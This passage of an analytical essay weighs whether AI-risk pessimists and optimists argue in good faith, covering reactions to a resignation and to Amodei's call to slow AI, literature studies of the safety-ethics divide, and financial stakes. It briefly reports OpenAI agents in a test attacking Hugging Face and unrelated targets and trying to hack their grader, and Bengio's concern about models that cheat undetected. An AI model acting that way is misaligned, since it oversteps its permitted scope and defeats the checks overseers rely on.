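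Two of the three laureates responded almost at once. Asked on the BBC's Newsnight about Hubinger's estimate, Hinton called it "not unreasonable". According to 董's Chinese report *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, Bengio said that scientists at the leading companies often notice risks months before the public can use a model, and that society needs to take their views very seriously. But in a blog post on September 11 he warned that the companies' attempts to fix misbehaving models might only be hiding the problem, by rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught.

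On September 12 Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the data platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company with much the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic would begin the first step on its own.

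Amodei expected people not to believe him, noting that Anthropic's warnings had long drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. He twice conceded that the Hugging Face attack was "easy to dismiss", once because nobody was hurt and once because it looked like one company's failure. Both times he answered the objection without questioning anyone's motives. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis agreed with him within hours.

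### How other researchers responded

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, made the most detailed accusation against Coxon. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says he thinks Coxon's resignation was part of an organized media campaign by effective altruists. He grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and praises his skill, citing a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He says he would probably hire Coxon if Coxon weren't a doomer.

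Goertzel bases his case on what Coxon did before he worked in AI. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The next year he won a scholarship from the foundation behind Open Philanthropy. Goertzel puts it at $20,159 but admits that the exact figure is online gossip. Effective altruism's career advisers have long encouraged talented people to take jobs at the leading AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel concludes that Coxon brought his fears to the job and then presented them as something he had learned there.

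Goertzel is saying that Coxon's testimony contains less evidence than it seems to, not that Coxon is lying about the risk. If Coxon already expected a catastrophe when he arrived, his still expecting one three years later is weaker evidence than if he had arrived as an optimist. It is still some evidence, because three years inside could have reassured him and did not. How much depends on whether he would have changed his mind given good reason, which we can't determine from a list of his old scholarships.

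Other researchers argued about the Hugging Face attack itself. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sealed environments meant to hold them were leaky and badly designed. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, had already blamed that summer's attacks on weak containment rather than any drive towards autonomy in the systems, though he also called such models the most powerful cyberweapons ever built.

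Amodei, by contrast, says the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and that they tried to hack the system grading their work. Mitchell's point about the open door is compatible with this account, but LeCun's claim that the agents simply did as they were told is hard to reconcile with it. Investigators can check logs, so the two sides could make progress on this dispute without trusting each other.

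Michael I. Jordan and Gary Marcus had doubts about the insiders' expertise, but neither they nor Goertzel nor LeCun claimed that the people warning of extinction secretly thought AI was safe.

### What officials, investors and commentators said

That accusation came mostly from outside the field. On September 14, President Trump dismissed the warnings in a series of posts, writing, "I am the Hoax Buster" (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026). *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against America and grouped fear of AI with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments.

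David Sacks, one of Trump's allies in the technology industry, had for some time blamed alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. After Coxon's posts spread, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the uproar was a coordinated psychological operation, or "psyop", connected with the coming election and growing competition from open-source AI. According to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), the investors around Sacks and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen call the pessimists a "cult" and accuse them of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush their rivals.

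Trump also asked why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. The question is hard to reconcile with his allies' theory, which depends on the rules helping those companies. If regulation would hurt Anthropic, Amodei's call for it is evidence that he is sincere.

The charge that the warnings were a sales tactic came from bloggers and journalists. Trent, a technology writer, said that Anthropic already has a marketing department and that "it is called 'existential risk'". He thought the proposal to slow down would protect Anthropic's market position. Ball was more cautious. He thought that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith and that many people who make extreme claims about AI believe them, but that alarm "might even become a kind of salesmanship". He did doubt Hubinger's number, which seemed to him "plucked out of thin air".

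In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but doesn't believe this of Altman or Musk. Still, he thinks Amodei's fears about AI come second to his business. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Karpf thinks Amodei would have delayed the sale if he were worried enough. He also points out that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic.

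Critics have accused both AI pessimists and the AI industry of cult thinking. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) applied the charge to the industry's faith in superintelligence, including a pitch to investors by Musk's company SpaceX. She objected to the belief that AI will soon surpass all of humanity and solve its problems, and that companies therefore have a moral duty to build it as fast as they can. Many investors who call pessimists a cult have put money behind that belief.

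Pessimists and their defenders made accusations too. In October 2026 Alexander attributed the corporate-plot theories to "cynical commentators" and called all the theories clearly false. In July 2025 Amodei had responded more angrily to Jensen Huang's claim that Amodei thought only Anthropic should build AI, calling it an "outrageous lie." That accusation was about what Amodei had said, not whether Huang sincerely thinks AI is safe. In November 2026, Amodei answered the suspicion of a commercial motive more calmly, recalling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016, long before Anthropic existed.

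The speakers' roles largely predict what they denied.

| Speaker | Role | Speaking of | Grants | Denies or doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | AI researcher | Coxon | Sincerity about the risk, technical skill | Openness about where his fear came from |
| LeCun | AI researcher and founder | Amodei | Sincerity about the risk, by 2026 | Truth-seeking, judgment |
| Ball | Science journalist | Coxon and Hubinger | Good faith | Competence to estimate the risk |
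| Karpf | Media scholar | Amodei | Sincerity | That safety comes before profit |
| Trent | Blogger | Anthropic | Nothing | Sincerity |
| Sacks | Investor, Trump adviser | People who warn of extinction | Nothing | Sincerity |
| Trump | President | People who warn of extinction | Nothing | Sincerity |

People who know the field have good reason to be more careful than Sacks and Trump about alleging dishonesty. A researcher has often met the people she disagrees with, or trained alongside them, and knows that they expressed the same views in private before there was money to be made from them. Sacks and Trump had a policy to defend, and the public can follow a charge of fraud more easily than an argument about alignment. Researchers may also have softened what they said because they expect to work with each other again. Whichever explanation is right, readers who rely on September's headlines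 to judge what experts think of each other will mostly learn what politicians and investors think.

### Why insults travel further than respect

Even the experts' own words make their relations look worse than they are, because reporters look for conflict and it attracts attention on social media. Forlini's interview ran under a headline about LeCun thinking Amodei is "deluded", which left out LeCun's argument about badly designed test environments, one that an engineer at Anthropic might partly accept. Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, told Ball that Coxon's and Hubinger's posts received huge coverage "because these kinds of things always do". She was talking about frightening claims, but insults attract coverage in the same way.

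Selective press coverage can make experts seem much more hostile to their opponents than they are. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of what experts say about their opponents is hostile, and that a hostile remark is 20 times as likely as a civil one to reach the press. Just over half of the remarks quoted in the press would then be hostile (100 for every 95 civil ones). Nobody can work out the true rate from famous quarrels, because that would take a count of hostile remarks in ordinary posts and papers.

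There is also a bias in the other direction, because people who despise their opponents may keep it to themselves, and those who respect them least will decline to debate them at all. This bias affects what people say in public, while the preference for conflict affects which of their statements others hear about. For example, LeCun's "inadvertently" was one of the more generous things he said about pessimists in 2023, but it hardly made headlines.

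### Agreement in writing

The clearest case of the two sides giving each other credit came in November 2025, when the magazine Asterisk published a joint statement of the common ground between two opposed and widely read accounts of AI's future. One of them, *AI 2027*, appeared that April and imagines AI taking over AI research and, in one of two endings, wiping out humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports that Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI killing everyone at about 80%.

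The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, and see adaptation by people and institutions as the main limit on its effects. They consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy and don't offer one. They are optimists only in the loose sense that they don't think building more capable AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

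Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, wrote the joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor. All five agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems must not control critical infrastructure or make the most important decisions. They wanted companies to be more open and accept audits, and governments to build the expertise to follow what companies do. They also agreed that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to improve AI very quickly.

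Among other points, they agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. Each side therefore accepts much of the other's picture if the other's assumption about AGI is right. Their dispute is mainly about a few questions that events will help settle, such as how soon strong AGI will come and how fast its effects would spread. By contrast, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project found hardly any question whose answer by 2030 would bring their views much closer together.

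The five authors did not write that they considered each other honest, but people rarely draw up a list of agreed facts with someone they think is lying, because they couldn't tell which concessions were real. They must also have thought each other competent enough for the agreement to be worth publishing. The list is the closest thing to a written statement of mutual respect, and each side could see the other's respect. But it covers only five people, who chose to cooperate. Their respect made their disagreement more precise, but Kokotajlo did not lower his estimate to match Narayanan's outlook, nor did Narayanan adopt his.

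Even Amodei and LeCun agree on more than their insults suggest. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and he rejects the idea that it is fixed. LeCun says accidents like the one at OpenAI are "totally preventable" if companies design their systems well. Both treat safety as something engineers can achieve, though LeCun expects them to succeed and Amodei fears they will run out of time.

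In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with Rishi Bommasani, moved a little closer to the pessimists in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe AI as transformative, expect its abilities to keep growing fast, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, the central event of *AI 2027*. They don't assume that superintelligence would follow, and they still expect the pace of human and organizational change to determine how soon AI's effects arrive. Their main practical recommendation is to make society more resilient, which a pessimist could support without sharing their forecast.

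## How often the camps engage, ignore or attack each other in writing

Famous quarrels don't show how often experts attack each other, but several research teams have counted what happens across thousands of papers and posts.

Two of the largest counts compare the fields of AI safety and AI ethics, a division that only partly matches the one between pessimists and optimists. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, and some of them write about catastrophe. Ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. An ethics researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely is an optimist about extinction, even if AI's present harms alarm her. But a safety researcher who tests how well image-recognition systems cope with noise may think extinction is just as unlikely. Papers in either field rarely say how likely the author thinks extinction is.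 Jensen Huang and most superforecasters belong to neither field.

### 3,555 papers

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) covers 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of that field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety researchers have no peer-reviewed conference of their own, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales.

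| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never mentions it | Stays within its own field's framing, or treats the other field only as an opponent to discredit |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics or techniques from both, but only in passing or as a method |
| 3 | Discusses its positions, or makes the tension between the fields a major thread | Argues that the two fields' concerns are connected |
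| 4 | Makes its positions, or the relationship between the fields, the central topic | Builds a framework, method or proposal that serves both |

Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. Combining the two scales gives four modes of engagement, shown here for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
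| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to it, and most of the rest mentioned it only in passing. Twenty-six ethics papers confronted the other field, compared with six safety papers. These were 5.5% of the ethics papers that referred to safety and 0.9% of the safety papers that referred to ethics.

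Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe radical confrontation as an active effort to discredit the other side, but a courteous rebuttal that engages closely with the other field and borrows nothing from it would get the same scores. One of their examples, a paper arguing that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do, criticizes an argument rather than the character of the people making it. Probably far fewer than 32 papers therefore question anyone's honesty, although the count would miss a passing insult in a disengaged paper.

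They also describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but most of the 3,373 papers probably don't reflect such a refusal. Someone writing about how to protect a model from tampered training data has little reason to discuss racial bias in hiring. To judge whether 95.4% is unusually high, we would need the same figure for two neighboring fields that have no quarrel, such as two branches of medicine.

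To check the language model's accuracy, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first put in the three rarer modes, plus 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance), was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations wherever they had disagreed with its scores, and changed their own scores if the explanations convinced them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were, so the earlier ones are a better guide to the model's accuracy.

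The small counts could therefore be fairly inaccurate. The finding that most papers don't engage with the other camp is much more reliable, because even if the model missed two papers for every one it placed in the rarer modes, 86% would still be disengaged.

The papers in the three rarer modes also contained less disagreement than the modes' names imply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a second model to record which risks and remedies these papers discussed and what position each paper took on them. Of 1,254 instances, the paper endorsed the risk or remedy in 71%, endorsed it with conditions in 26%, and contested it in only 1.4% (about 17). Nobody checked these labels independently.

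Only 55 of these papers dealt with the theme closest to the dispute between pessimists and optimists, which is how to anticipate a catastrophe and whether researchers are framing it properly. According to one of them, the experts who stress that AI is inevitable are often those who stand to benefit from government support for it. This is the charge, in academic language, that commercial interests sway experts without their realizing it, and it is much milder than David Sacks's posts.

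### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together in the same two fields. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped the collaborations among the 4,564 authors who wrote at least two of the selected papers.

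They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of all pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9% were linked by a chain of at most five co-author steps, compared with the 21.5% expected if the field labels were random.

Roytburg and Miller call this a schism, but some of their figures suggest something milder. About 51% of authors in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so many people at least touch on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the fields, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two. But when they shuffled the field labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the ordinary fact that a few prolific academics have many connections.

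Counting co-authored papers would also miss the contact between two researchers who read each other closely for years but never collaborated. The citation figures from the larger collection of papers are better evidence of who reads whom, though researchers don't cite everything they read.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, mainly about using human participants in research. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did. Interviewees who discussed the split between AI safety and AI ethics thought the two fields had similar goals. One said that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same", and that it was hard to find experts from the other field to talk to.

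Some of them did express distrust. A technical researcher thought people might find qualitative evidence, such as interviews, "easier to manipulate" than numbers, and suspected AI safety people of some prejudice against traditional academia. A policy manager at a nonprofit worried that AI companies have a business reason to make their models look robust. These remarks concern methods and incentives, and the last is about companies, so they are weak evidence that researchers in the two fields think each other dishonest.

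Bo and colleagues also asked participants to rate several risks, including human extinction. Technical, governance and social researchers gave broadly similar ratings to each risk, and extinction was among the highest rated. This also suggests that a researcher's field is a poor guide to whether she is a pessimist. However, the rating multiplied likelihood by severity, so someone who thought extinction very unlikely could still have rated it highly. Most participants were recruited through a conference on both safety and ethics, which people who despise the other field would probably avoid.

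### Optimists and pessimists on one podcast

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong sorted speakers on the Lex Fridman Podcast by their attitude to AI risk instead of by field. Many prominent optimists and pessimists have been interviewed on the show. The latest version of the study covers transcripts of 493 episodes, up to March 2026.

Language models broke each guest's case into a conclusion and its premises. Each premise was a statement about present facts, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgment. The researchers paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, the conclusions could not both be true.

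For those pairs, the models looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. For instance, LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to contain bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep modifying themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

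| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions account for the remainder. The second column of figures shows how often each type would cause a disagreement if all premises were equally contentious. Speakers disagreed over causes and forecasts more often than this, and over present facts and values less often. Values seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, where one guest might accept that a chatbot reduces loneliness but deny that it offers real friendship, though there were too few of those arguments to be sure. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* reported no significant disagreement on moral values about existential risk, but the newer figures show a small amount.

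Aumann's theorem applies to a dispute about whether failures will be recoverable, so an honest opponent's opinion on that question is evidence. The small role of values matters because the theorem doesn't apply to disputes about values.

But the study offers little evidence about whether the opponents are honest. Koçak and colleagues assume that speakers intend to be coherent, as a skilled liar also would, and make no claim about speakers' motives. Speakers also left 42.5% of the value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but this tested only the extraction, which is easier than identifying the disagreement that underlies the others.

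Optimists complain that pessimists rely on long chains of reasoning. Across all the AI topics discussed on the show, pessimistic conclusions rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

### Ten thousand posts

Accusations are much easier to find on social media. For his September 2026 analysis, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X, and identified dozens of accounts promoting attacks on people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", and attacking the model-testing organization METR. All nine became much more common immediately after Jacob Coxon's resignation.

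Many of the most active accounts belonged to organizations with a stake in regulation, including the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the All-In podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Some others had uncertain links to the AI industry. A few had no known links, such as the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. Some left-wing critics also joined in because they consider fears about AI to be industry hype.

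Johnston is a party to the dispute. He founded and runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and lists countering "corporate propaganda" among its aims. It says it takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he discussed subpoenas that OpenAI had served on nonprofit critics, including his own group. Landymore reported for Futurism that Johnston found it "a bit scary" when the company's representatives came to his door.

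He had investigated some of the same political groups before. According to the publication Obsolete, he caught Build American AI, a group connected with Leading the Future, paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear critics of the industry. Leading the Future said an outside vendor had used the service without its knowledge.

That history bears on what Johnston chose to look for, but it doesn't make his data wrong, and a reader can check who runs the accounts he names. He searched for attacks on people who warn about AI, and a similar search for posts calling optimists paid shills would probably have found plenty too. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI, and says the accusation of running an influence campaign fits both sides.

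Not every post in his collection accuses anyone of dishonesty. Another of the nine lines of attack was that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary, which is an ordinary policy argument. He also gives no total for all posts about AI, so his count of 10,000 can't be converted to a rate and compared with the 1.5% of ethics papers that confront safety research.

The contrast between the papers and the posts is still too large to come only from how people searched. It exists partly because reviewers would probably strike out a sentence calling another field a cult, while posts aren't reviewed. The papers also come from researchers and the posts largely from political groups, investors and commentators, so the posts don't show what researchers think but leave out of their papers. Researchers' own informal writing falls between the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that their collection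 may miss what happens on social media and on forums such as LessWrong, where many safety researchers argue.

### What silence means for the theorems

Bob changed his mind only after Ann had heard his estimate and kept her own. Her first answer taught him nothing, and a paper that presents a view of AI risk without mentioning the other side is like that answer. Readers learn what the author thinks, but they can't tell whether she weighed the opposing view and rejected it or never looked at it. So even if they think she is perfectly honest and able, they have no reason to change their minds just because she hasn't changed hers.

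A little silence between the camps is enough to make the theorems inapplicable. Under Neeman's limit, two people with a common prior can't hold credences of 20% and 0.12% if those credences are common p-belief for any p above about 0.80. Suppose a pessimist thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain optimist has never heard her estimate and couldn't guess it. She is then at most 75% sure that he knows what she thinks, so p can't be higher than 0.75. The limit then no longer rules out the gap, even though neither person suspects anyone of lying, bias or incompetence. A 25% doubt is modest, since most papers in each field never mention the other field.

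Most researchers therefore don't meet the theorems' conditions for agreement, whether or not they are honest. Two people who don't read each other haven't begun the exchange that would make their opinions common knowledge. This explains why their disagreement can persist without contradicting the theorems, but not why it began, which takes different evidence or different priors.

The camps' failure to engage each other in writing can explain only some of their disagreement. Authors may read work they don't cite, and the best-known opinions are widely available. Hinton and LeCun, for example, each know roughly what the other thinks. Lack of contact can explain disagreement among the thousands of researchers who have never dealt with the other side, but not among the participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, who heard each other out for weeks.

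Accusatory posts reach the other side, but they don't supply the information missing from the papers. Someone who posts that AI safety is a doomer cult shows that he distrusts its members, but he usually doesn't give his own probability of catastrophe or say whether he considered theirs before settling on it. A safety researcher who sees many such posts and reads no papers by optimists may conclude that optimists in general hold her in contempt, even though most of the posts came from people who do no research on the question.

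An author could supply the missing answer in a sentence or two by stating the other side's estimate, her own independent estimate, and her estimate after taking theirs into account. Hinton came close when he explained why his public figure is lower than his independent estimate.

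## Whether the charges of hype, cult thinking and commercial capture hold up

These charges have implications that outsiders can check. If warnings of extinction are hype or a bid for regulatory capture, they should come mainly from people with AI to sell, and should have started once those people had something to sell. If money explains optimism, very low estimates of the risk should come mainly from people with a stake in the industry. If AI safety is a cult, its members should depend on each other for money and companionship, and those who dissent should lose both.

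### The case against a corporate plot

In his October 2026 essay, Alexander responds to the charges of hype and regulatory capture, and to a third theory, that companies talk about extinction to distract from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.

His first argument is that experts outside the big AI companies are just as worried as those inside. Besides Hinton and Bengio, he names Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. He also cites the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of respondents put the risk at 10% or more. He doesn't split the answers by employer, but he says most respondents were academics with no company affiliation. That limits how much corporate interest can explain. If 70 of every 100 respondents were academics, for example, at least 20 of them (about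 29%) must have put the risk at 10% or more, even if all 30 of the others did too.

Academics could still have got their worry from the companies' publicity. Alexander's second argument makes this less likely, because some of the warnings predate the companies. Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he had no job in technology, in a 62-page debate about strategy with Yudkowsky and others. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared companies would neglect safety in an arms race, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that AI labs might form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how they would raise more money and win.

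Amodei's 2026 plan, in which companies agree on limits and governments then negotiate, looks much like the one his adviser presented four years before Anthropic existed. That counts against the charge that he invented it to protect Anthropic's market position. Altman, too, wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

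Alexander's third argument is that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". A company that tells customers its product might kill them could scare them off, and one that asks for regulation might get rules it can't operate under. The heads of companies with far more to sell seem to have recognized these risks. In late 2024 Musk was the only leader of a very large technology company who had plainly called AI a threat to human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had all dismissed the idea. If fear of extinction helped sell software or chips, at least one of them would probably have tried using it.

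### Profiting from a sincere warning

These arguments work well against the theory that companies made up the danger, but less well against the subtler suspicion that people who honestly came to believe in it have since found that belief useful, and now repeat it more loudly or at more convenient times than they otherwise would.

Altman's record shows how hard this is to judge. By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was disruption to jobs. A cynic will say that he stoked fear while OpenAI needed support and stopped when optimism became more profitable. He may also have changed his mind, or stayed worried and stopped talking about it. But if commercial pressure did influence his public statements in those years, it made them more optimistic just as sales took off, which is the opposite of what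 the hype theory predicts.

A firm can sincerely believe its warnings about AI and still benefit from them. The technology publication Reboot ran an essay arguing that people who think they are working to prevent extinction are really solving the old problem of building "a product that people will pay for". A model that reliably does what its users intend is safer and also sells better. Anthropic's reputation for caution presumably helps it attract customers and recruits.

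The same is true of regulation. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines. According to the column, the airlines gained control of the board, and in 40 years it never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Passengers did need protection from unsafe planes, but the established airlines still benefited when the government kept competitors out. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames the fear of superintelligence itself for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. That could happen even if everyone involved were sincere. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

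One way to look for commercial capture is to ask who would pay for the rules. According to eNCA, Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, says safety regulation threatens small companies that can't afford to comply. The first step of Amodei's plan avoids this problem because it would put outside evaluators inside the leading companies, starting with his own. His proposed limits on the pace of progress are easier to suspect, because they would help whichever firms were ahead at the time to stay ahead. But a sincere pessimist would want such limits too, so proposing them doesn't show whether Amodei is sincere.

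### People who gave up equity

Resignations are better evidence, because a person who talks about extinction only to raise a company's value has no reason to give up shares in it. The evidence supports the two best-known cases, although the reported sums need some correction.

When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, his refusal to promise not to criticize the company "would have cost him approximately $2 million in equity", according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024). Luisa Rodriguez, introducing him on a podcast, said that refusing "meant giving up millions of dollars". But *OpenAI Fallout* quotes a memo in which OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity (shares that already belonged to them) and would not do so, whether or not they had signed such a promise. He therefore risked the money but probably didn't lose it, assuming the company kept its word.

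What he expected at the time is better evidence of his sincerity than how things turned out. He wrote online that the equity he was giving up was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $2 million, he expected to have at most about $350,000 left.

Jacob Coxon's financial sacrifice is harder to estimate. Alexander says that Coxon likely gave up millions, but *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) gives no figure. Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their stock vests, so he left two months before he would have owned any. Other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably already received their shares, so leaving cost them less.

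Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a critic who believes that talk of extinction inflates the value of AI companies could point out that he stands to gain from it. But he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Someone who wanted to cause as much alarm as possible would probably have left out the remark about Anthropic.

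Pessimists' own beliefs reduce what they expect to lose by this kind of sacrifice. If Kokotajlo expected the catastrophe he considers 80% likely to come before he could spend the money, $2 million in shares was worth only about $400,000 to him, because he had a one in five chance of enjoying it. Someone faking the fear would have expected to lose the full $2 million. This doesn't weaken the sacrifice as evidence of sincerity, because an act that costs believers less than pretenders helps a listener tell them apart.

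Most AI company employees who worry about AI have not resigned, and their position is more ambiguous. Johnston reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI labs endorsed pacing AI development. Signing was a much smaller sacrifice than quitting would have been. Still, it would be strange for so many people to ask for a slowdown in their own industry if they privately thought the danger was invented.

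### The money behind optimism

Some prominent optimists and opponents of regulation have a lot of money at stake. LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company, and Huang's company makes the chips that AI runs on. Brockman said in court that his stake in OpenAI was worth $30 billion, according to Celebrity Net Worth. Altman, by contrast, owned no equity in OpenAI as of February 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that he was worth $3.1 billion, partly from investments in other companies.

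Some of this money goes into politics. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or a halt to new data centers. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that the group, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, has spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections, and that Brockman and his wife initially promised it $50 million.

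That promise is weak evidence of what Brockman believes. If new rules reduced the value of a $30 billion stake by 1%, he would lose $300 million, six times what he pledged. Someone in his position might spend the money to protect his fortune, even if he put the risk of extinction at 10%, or he might spend it because he sincerely thinks regulation would do harm.

He has since backed away from the pledge under pressure from his own staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Many of them probably own OpenAI shares too, so they were opposing a campaign meant to protect their own wealth. This suggests that income doesn't reliably determine what people in the industry think about regulation.

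Pessimists also have political money. eNCA reports that Anthropic now leads a fundraising effort to match the spending of Andreessen and his allies. A sincerely worried company would do this, but so would one seeking favorable rules. Anyone who treats donations to Leading the Future as proof of bad faith therefore has to treat Anthropic's the same way.

A fairer test would compare the risk estimates of researchers in companies with those of researchers in universities. The company researchers should give lower estimates if money makes people optimistic, and higher ones if it makes them exaggerate. Alexander says that people at AI companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who never worked there or who have left, but he gives examples rather than counts. The London survey compared the greatest worries of company and university researchers but didn't collect probability estimates.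 Even equal estimates wouldn't prove that money has no effect, since some employees might understate the danger while others exaggerate it.

Alexander's first two arguments can also be used to defend the optimists. Many people without an AI company are optimists too. Superforecasters depend on a reputation for accuracy, and Narayanan and Kapoor work at Princeton, so commercial capture can't explain why they think a catastrophe is unlikely.

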